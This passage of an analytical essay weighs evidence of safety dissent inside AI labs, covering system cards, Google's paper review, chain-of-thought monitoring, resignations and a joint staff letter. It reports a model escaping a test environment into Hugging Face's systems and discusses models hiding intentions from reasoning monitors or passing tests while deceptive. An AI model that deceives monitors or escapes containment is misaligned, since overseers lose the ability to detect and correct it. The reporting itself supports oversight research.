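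The procedure for reaching these judgments also makes a recorded split unlikely. As with risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision for Opus 4.6. They had feedback from a separate Alignment Stress Testing team, but Anthropic doesn't describe that feedback. By Opus 4.8, the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how a new model changed the company's risk assessment. When one person decides, there is no vote to split, so the absence of a split vote from Anthropic's cards doesn't show how much the staff agreed. Any minority views would be in the internal feedback.

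Inconsistent wording within a system card isn't good evidence of internal disagreement either. In the June card, Anthropic originally described the risk from misalignment as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed section. On 25 June, it changed the summary to match the section and listed the change as a correction.

### Whether a mistaken company's card would look different

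The Claude Opus 4 card described Anthropic running the same safety tests on many versions of the model during training. One critic suspected that the company used the results to guide training and released the model once it passed most of the tests. A model released this way will have passed whether it is safe or has only learned to do well on those tests. The critic concluded that the card would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive and Anthropic had wrongly believed its checks were good enough. If so, a reassuring card is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

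Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied publicly, disputing the description of the process. They said they had not trained the model to pass a fixed set of alignment tests, and denied that the assessment was meant as proof of safety. One of them had felt nervous while helping to write it and thought nervousness was a reasonable reaction for readers too. This employee was defending the company's document and its purpose, so the remark wasn't dissent. The employee added that colleagues might disagree.

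In their best reply to the critic, the staff said they had tested snapshots of the model from different stages of training, as well as similar older models. A model hiding its aims would probably have slipped up at some stage, for example by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests, and they had seen nothing like that. This answers the critic directly, because the results would have looked different if the company had been wrong. It isn't conclusive, and the staff accepted that their methods could miss problems, especially in more capable models. Readers also have to trust the company's account, since much of the evidence came from informal experiments that didn't fit in the card.

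One of the staff members was also confident because they thought Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to keep up such a deception. Such arguments depend on being able to measure what a model can't do. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's main evidence about research ability was the survey in which 2% and 45% counted as the same answer. On research ability, the critic's challenge would therefore have been harder to answer for the Opus 4.6 card than for the card that prompted it.

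## Caveats in research papers

A warning in a research paper looks more like its authors' own opinion than one in a system card does, but their employer can often ask for changes before publication.

### From draft to publication

Google's review process is unusually well documented, because journalists obtained internal emails and policy pages during a dispute in late 2020. The main sources are Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, which reprints emails from both sides, and a Reuters report that ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). A paper at Google went through roughly these steps:

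1. Authors cleared the topic. From about June 2020, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they pursued "sensitive topics", which included bias in Google's own services. A researcher who expected trouble could simply pick another subject.
2. Colleagues read the draft and suggested changes, including caveats about the method.
3. Company reviewers checked it, traditionally for problems such as leaked trade secrets. They could ask for changes or refuse permission. Google said it required two weeks for this.
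4. A conference or journal sent the paper to outside referees, who might ask the authors to admit more limitations.
5. The authors prepared a final version. Managers could still step in, as one did shortly before a paper on recommendation software came out.

Someone reading the finished paper can't usually tell which of these steps added a caveat, or whether one of them removed a stronger one.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

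Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2020 with colleagues at Google and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. Bender gave the draft to a reporter, and MIT Technology Review described it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The draft questioned whether developers had thought enough about the risks of large language models, such as the one Google's search engine relied on. It discussed the cost and carbon emissions of training, biased text in datasets too large to check, research effort that could have gone elsewhere, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding.

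Google's managers told Gebru to retract the paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she and her co-authors had shared it only a day before the deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He also said the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. A manager then read her the objections from a confidential document without telling her who had written them. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because Gebru could have told the teams about the planned paper without giving them a draft.

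Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including that it name everyone consulted in the review. Google said it accepted her resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her.

The evidence suggests that Google's leadership objected to the paper's argument as well as its scholarship. Gebru and her coauthors could have added missing references, but Gebru said that after she asked what she could change and replied to the objections in detail, she was again ordered to retract the paper. The draft already cited 128 works. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these weren't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. But Dean said that Google had approved dozens of earlier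 papers by the same researchers, so it can't have been blocking everything they wrote.

The authors presented the paper in 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to Bender's page *Stochastic Parrots*. The published version gives their views on large language models but does not mention that Google had told them to withdraw it.

### What reviewers changed in three other papers

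Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Its account of the changes, in Insurance Journal, makes it possible to compare earlier wording with what Google published:

| Subject of the paper | Before the changes | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recommends content | It could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and increase political polarisation. The draft named YouTube. | It can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors removed all references to Google products. |
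| Translation | A more pointed reference to Google Translate's mistakes | The authors used Google Translate. A separate sentence mentions fixing inaccurate translations. |
| Models that reproduce their training data | Such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. | The authors removed the legal risks. |

The first change is the most troubling, because a warning became something close to an advertisement. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding real challenges. Legal caution better explains the third change. The researchers had found that models could reproduce personal data and a page of a Harry Potter book, and a company has an obvious reason not to publish its own staff's opinion that this may be illegal.

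These edits show what the company wanted, but not how the authors felt. Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm. One was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and the first author of the model card proposal. She said blocking papers on grounds other than good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

Google declined to comment to Reuters. In a statement that month, Dean said the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. He also said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. Reuters could count only the cases it was told about, so the actual rate may be higher than three altered papers in 200.

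### Newer disputes at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and several layers of approval among the new rules. DeepMind told the Financial Times that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

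Most of this looks like ordinary commercial secrecy. A company that delays a paper on a new training method is probably trying to keep the method from rivals, and the paper's authors may have no safety objection to the delay. A report about unflattering results is more relevant here. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. The researchers said the same of work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so protecting Google's image can't have been the only motive.

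Some researchers may have left DeepMind because of its publication rules. According to figures from the research firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), DeepMind now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who leaves, down from roughly twelve. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but the evidence is only a correlation, and rivals were recruiting hard. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

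Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's sources as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had also left. The sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace.

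Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. OpenAI also maintained that its economists still published rigorous analysis, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI has since brought in outside economists part-time to "lead their own work", in the words of its programme page.

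Cunningham's message is good evidence of a disagreement about what OpenAI should publish, but much weaker evidence of one about safety. Someone can think a company plays down job losses and still approve of how it tests its models. Kwon's reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI held papers back. But if leadership prefers research that comes with a solution, a paper that only documents harm will probably be harder to get through review.

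### A recommendation that executives signed

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked AI developers to protect a way of supervising models that relies on reading their chain of thought, the reasoning many models now write out before they act or answer. A second automated system can flag signs of bad intent in this text, which are sometimes as plain as "Let's hack".

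This works partly because, in the standard architecture, information passes through a stack of layers and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written reasoning. Models also tend to write down their thoughts when they don't need to, though this habit is less reliable. Developers could lose both advantages. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions, and a new architecture might let it do more of its thinking without writing anything.

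The paper has 41 authors, including eleven from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. They include Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief research officer and chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Four other experts endorsed it: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever.

They made three requests of developers:

- Develop standard tests of how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning.
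- Publish the results in system cards once credible tests exist, along with the methods and their limitations.
- Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The third request is mild. If monitoring became harder during training, developers "might prefer" an earlier version of the model. They might also accept a small loss in exchange for a much better-behaved model. A developer that released a model with a new, less readable architecture was supposed to explain the decision in the system card. The paper had authors from competing companies, so it could probably include only what all of them would accept.

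Chen and Pachocki were part of OpenAI's leadership when the recommendation appeared, so at OpenAI, at least, it was not dissent by worried staff.

### What the labs did next

OpenAI did much of what the 2025 paper recommended. It built a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released part of the suite for other developers and promised to report results in future system cards for as long as this kind of monitoring remained an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. They also added results to the system cards of four older models. Pachocki co-wrote both this post and the 2025 paper.

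*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) compared disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators, such as how readable a model's reasoning is and how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses. No company had reported all five, though each indicator had been reported by at least one. Most of the figures came from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

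The labs also reported that monitoring was getting harder. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

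Both OpenAI and Anthropic exposed models' reasoning to the systems that scored them in training, a danger the 2025 paper described. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* covers OpenAI's case and mentions that the problem affected 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models.

These gaps between recommendation and practice have different explanations. The training problem was an error. OpenAI found it with a system it had built to detect such cases, and published an analysis after showing Redwood Research a draft. The reviewer mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. OpenAI left out how much training it had done because it treats that as commercially sensitive. The reviewer considered this the most important missing fact. The omission weakened the safety argument, but for a reason unrelated to internal dissent.

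Changed circumstances explain only part of the Astra release, because OpenAI decided how to build the model and whether to release it. OpenAI reported that the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning, which the 2025 paper had warned might happen. Media reports attributed the change to a new architecture that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI met the paper's second request by disclosing the decline. The release alone doesn't show whether it met the third, because a company can weigh a bad result seriously and still go ahead.

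The paper can't show that anyone at OpenAI opposed the release, since it came out more than a year earlier. Evidence of that would be an objection to Astra in particular from one of the paper's six OpenAI authors. The release is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own post on scheming, which had urged developers to preserve the transparency of models' reasoning because the field was unprepared for capable models with opaque reasoning. Any inconsistency is mainly between two things the company did, so it bears more on OpenAI's sincerity than on whether its researchers agreed.

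A change in OpenAI's wording is also hard to interpret. When Korbak, Carroll and colleagues announced new tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, they referred to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models. In the April post, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong" pressure of this kind. Carroll co-wrote both, so a change of writers doesn't fully explain the difference. The newer wording would be more consistent with some accidental grading, but it might just be looser.

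### Limitations, disclaimers and recommendations

In their limitations section, Korbak and colleagues warned that a model's reasoning can look harmless while the model is misaligned, and that future models may learn to hide their thoughts. They also wrote that firm commitments to protect written reasoning could get in the way of better safety methods. These caveats are useful for anyone deciding how far to trust monitoring of written reasoning, but they are almost no evidence of dissent, because careful researchers write limitations sections whether or not they agree with their employer.

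The paper also has a disclaimer that it represents the authors' views and not necessarily those of their institutions. Chen and Pachocki were helping to run OpenAI when they published it, so the disclaimer doesn't mean that an author disagrees with the company. A paper with 41 authors from many organisations almost had to include something like it.

A recommendation that the employer hasn't adopted is more informative than either, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. It must be specific enough for them to tell whether the company has followed it. "Publish the results in system cards" is specific enough, but "consider monitorability" barely is. The employer must also have had a real chance to adopt it. Even then, a gap shows only that practice differs from what the authors wanted when they wrote the paper, and they may have changed their minds or lost interest since.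 The evidence of dissent becomes strong if an author repeats the recommendation after leadership has turned it down, especially if the author explicitly mentions that decision.

### Papers that never appear

The sharpest disagreements may concern papers that outsiders never see. In an invented example, a lab's researchers write 100 safety papers in a year, and ten of them directly criticise a leadership decision. Company reviewers approve 90% of the ordinary papers but only 20% of the critical ones, so the lab publishes 81 ordinary papers and two critical ones. An outsider would find that about 2.4% of the published papers criticise leadership, compared with 10% of the papers the researchers wrote.

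Toning down a critical paper can mislead readers more than blocking it. If the reviewers had instead toned down the other eight critical papers and published them, outsiders would count eight more papers that seem to show researchers content with their leadership. Authors may also censor themselves. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. A junior researcher who heard about that might not start such a paper.

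This doesn't mean the unpublished papers are full of dissent. Reviewers also hold back papers that reveal trade secrets or aren't very good, and outsiders rarely learn how many papers a lab rejected or why. In most disputes that become public, somebody left the company or leaked a document. Gebru's paper also benefited from having a co-author, Bender, with tenure at a university. Bender could give the draft to a journalist without risking a job at Google, but asked the journalist not to name the Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions.

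## Resignation statements and public posts by current staff

People who leave an AI lab can publish without the company reviewing the draft, so the plainest dissent on record comes from them. Their objections range from a single product to the whole industry. To judge how much a statement reveals about a company, it helps to check whether the writer names the employer and a decision leadership made, whether they describe events they witnessed, and whether anyone else who would know confirms the account.

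### Four departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. After resigning in May 2024, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, though he didn't describe a particular refusal, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes that line for comparison with later resignations. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

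Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in November 2024 and announced his departure in January 2025. He wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He thought even a lab that wanted to be responsible would speed up if others cut corners. These criticisms also applied to OpenAI's rivals, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied in public. Adler was more specific in an October 2025 essay in The New York Times, where he criticised OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content for adults. He also asked the company to publish evidence for its claim that it had dealt with users' mental health problems.

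Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter to colleagues that he also posted online. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. Gizmodo called the threat vague and mostly undefined, and noted that a footnote explained it as a "poly-crisis". Sharma also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, including within Anthropic, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. This is a first-hand account, but he didn't say what Anthropic had done. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been its head of safety. About two weeks later, the company published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without its old pledge to pause. Sharma didn't mention the policy in his letter, so the letter doesn't link his resignation to that change.

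Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI that same week, on the day it began testing ads in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on such conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody knew how to prevent. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles, but feared that the company would later weaken those principles to raise revenue. OpenAI had already promised that advertisers would not see conversations and that ads would not affect ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig named a decision more clearly than the other three did, but someone could share her view of advertising and have no objection to how OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

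Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than any of these. Here is how the five statements compare, judged by what was public at the time:

| Author | Names the employer | Names a decision | First-hand knowledge | Confirmed by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Yes | Partly: priorities and computing power | Yes, as co-head of the team affected | Partly, by Altman |
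| Adler | Yes, but criticises all labs | No | Little | No |
| Sharma | Yes | No | Yes, but without details | No |
| Hitzig | Yes | Yes: advertisements in ChatGPT | Partly: her main fear is about later changes | The decision was public |
| Coxon | Yes, two of them | No: he objects to racing in general | Yes, on what colleagues believe | Yes, on the danger |

### What Coxon wrote

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic that day, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Stanciuc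 (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

He wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to the passage that the blogger jabel reposted. (Nolan's version omits the word "many", which makes the criticism apply to all staff rather than some.) He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, but kept going because they believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

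Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose words that "sound sensible" for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reprints the passage. If Coxon is right, some lab leaders have hidden their own fear in public statements, which is different from hiding a disagreement with their staff.

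Coxon was more measured in an interview the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. According to the interview, he had been at Anthropic for only four months. His statement is good evidence of what one researcher thought of the company's strategy, and some evidence of what his colleagues said in private. It isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a safety rule, and he never claimed that it was.

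### The colleagues who replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was "correct here" and that people at the company really believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In the same exchange, he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

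Hubinger endorsed only part of what Coxon had written. "Trying its best" is hard to square with "neither company is acting responsibly". Their timeframes also differ. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, which most readers would take to mean 2030, and Hubinger wrote about the next ten years. Hubinger presented the 10% estimate as his own judgment and didn't derive it from any measurement.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue anyway because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, he wrote, but have no way to reliably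 align them. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

Confirmation from current staff is rare, and it matters more than Coxon's rank or length of service. Hubinger and Marks have worked on safety at the company and wrote under their own names, and readers can't dismiss them as former employees with a grievance. But the three replies aren't independent, because they came from people who do similar work at one company and were responding to the same thread. Marks was also describing his impression of other people's opinions, without giving numbers, and a safety researcher probably talks more to colleagues who worry about safety.

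Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) or to Huamani for *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller reply, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to the same post.

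Coxon's first post had 169 million views by then, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg draws on work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein about "availability cascades", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so Coxon's larger audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma. But the thread's popularity may have made it easier for colleagues to speak. If so, Hubinger and Marks were posting opinions they already held, which outsiders would have learned of later, or never, if fewer people had noticed Coxon.

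### A dispute about racing

The Coxon case doesn't fit well with the familiar picture of worried researchers and complacent executives at AI labs. If Marks is right about seniority, the executives are at least as frightened as their staff. The day before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Amodei published his own call for a slower pace four days after the resignation.

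People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to keep building, because the answer depends on what would happen if their own lab stopped. For example, a researcher and a chief executive might both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if their lab carries on (the figures here are invented). The executive thinks stopping would let a more careless rival take the lead, raising the chance to 12%. The researcher thinks stopping would make the race less intense, lowering the chance to 8%. The executive will want to continue and the researcher will want to stop, but asking them how dangerous AI is would not reveal that disagreement.

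Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and about China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He thus doubted the claim about rivals on which the argument for racing depends. He also differed from Amodei on the remedy. One of his posts suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon also thought that a private company should not decide when to start building self-improving AI. According to paddo, who compared the two texts, this last disagreement is the real one, and Amodei's "I agree with Jacob" was a way of keeping control of the decision.

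That may be too hard on Amodei, who was also asking for outside regulation. But leaders who share their staff's fears could have other reasons to continue. Marks listed commercial incentives first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The prospect of profit makes it easier to believe that one must win because rivals are worse.

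The familiar picture may still be partly right about OpenAI, where Coxon said many people had not taken in the stakes. It also isn't new for someone to leave a company and warn of disaster without having a quarrel with the employer. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and said that Google had acted very responsibly. Readers could learn a good deal from his departure about how he saw the risk, but almost nothing about dissent at Google.

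A reader looking for dissent learns much more from a statement like "We should not be building this now, even if others are" than from another warning that AI could kill everyone. A claim that leadership turned down a specific safeguard is also informative.

### The July letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, including ways to check that every company was keeping to an agreed pace. They didn't ask any company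 to slow down immediately.

The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. It had 1,224 signatures the next day and 1,324 when the blogger Simon Willison wrote about it in early August. Signers included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to lists in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jan Leike also signed, as an Anthropic employee.

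Andrew Trask worked out what share of each company had signed on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. thezvi reprints the figures:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn counts depend on what people write in their profiles and include sales, legal and office staff, who may never have heard of the statement before it appeared. The share among safety researchers must be much higher. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. That fits Marks's remark about seniority, but it would also happen if the organisers had asked senior people first. The threefold gap between Anthropic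 and OpenAI is consistent with what Coxon later wrote about the two staffs, though the signature of Anthropic's chief executive may have encouraged some of the 546 to sign.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their company's official position, not dissenting from leadership. The 96% who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree with it.

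Its wording also let people with different opinions sign the same text. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably wipe people out, complained that a phrase like "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security breaches or to human extinction. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the organisers were right to make it so. Readers therefore can't tell from the letter why any particular person signed it. Marks wrote that the letter was meant to express that many staff wanted to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had also talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

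The comments some signatories added are more revealing. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary, only that there should be a plan. Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll thought that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. All four work for OpenAI and signed the same sentence. Carroll went furthest beyond OpenAI's official statements, but he wasn't opposing any decision the company had made.

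### Contracts and equity

Leike posted his criticism when most people leaving OpenAI could not safely do the same. On the same day, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit papers included a lifelong promise not to disparage it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed.

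Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. That is a costly signal in the plainest sense, since hardly anyone would pay so much to express an opinion they didn't hold. (In the end he kept the equity.)

Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, the company told former employees that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement terms, unless the terms were mutual, and that it would remove such terms from its standard paperwork. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said the company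 would not enforce them. Anthropic has since added a promise about such terms to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Because of those contracts, silence or praise from a former OpenAI employee before May 2024 was almost no evidence of contentment. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. When he left in the same week as Leike, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial. Whatever his reasons, someone who read only that message would not have guessed that he had recently tried to replace the company's leader.

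Confidentiality agreements are still normal at every lab, and they keep staff from sharing details more than opinions. This makes the missing entries in the "names a decision" column harder to interpret, because Sharma and Coxon may have had no particular decision in mind, or may have had one they weren't free to describe.

Equity can also keep people quiet without any special clause. Staff who own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value, and staff whose shares haven't vested lose them by leaving. Coxon said Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any equity vests, and he left two months before that. Anthropic was then preparing for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a lot of money. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but this seems unlikely to have biased him against Anthropic, because his thread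 was at least as hard on OpenAI.

### What the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The following month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from going to regulators, which a federal rule forbids. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. That autumn, it published a policy on raising concerns that bans retaliation.

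California has since filled part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids the largest AI developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a safety danger, or to stop them through a contract. Four conditions limit the protection:

- The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
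- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.
- That risk must be a very large one, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- The disclosure must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

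The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Coxon's thread would meet almost none of these conditions. He worked on pretraining, described no breach or specific danger, and addressed the public. Hubinger and Marks do have safety jobs, but the Act doesn't cover posts on X. They were relying on Anthropic's tolerance, which they seem to have received, and perhaps on how bad it would have looked to punish them. European law is a little broader, though it still requires the person to be reporting a breach. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches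 of its AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to respond.

These laws give worried employees a reason to raise concerns through private channels, which outsiders can't see. The attorney general could therefore receive many reports in a year with no public resignations. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of lab employees' reports, without names, so the public will know slightly more about them.

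### Who leaves and who stays

People usually leave a job for several reasons, and they choose which one to announce. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after his thread about OpenAI. This fits his account, since he went on working on the same problem at a company he presumably thought took it more seriously, but it also meant he now worked for a competitor. Sharma said he wanted to explore a degree in poetry. Someone who is leaving because of exhaustion might talk about humanity's future because it seems more dignified than complaining about a manager.

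Coxon told reporters he was leaving the industry, which removes the most obvious commercial motive. He had planned his announcement with some care. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, who thinks anyone leaving with a message would do the same. Coxon openly sought to influence people, urging other researchers to take "this moment to call for different conditions". His planning doesn't make his description of his colleagues less accurate, and those colleagues backed it up.

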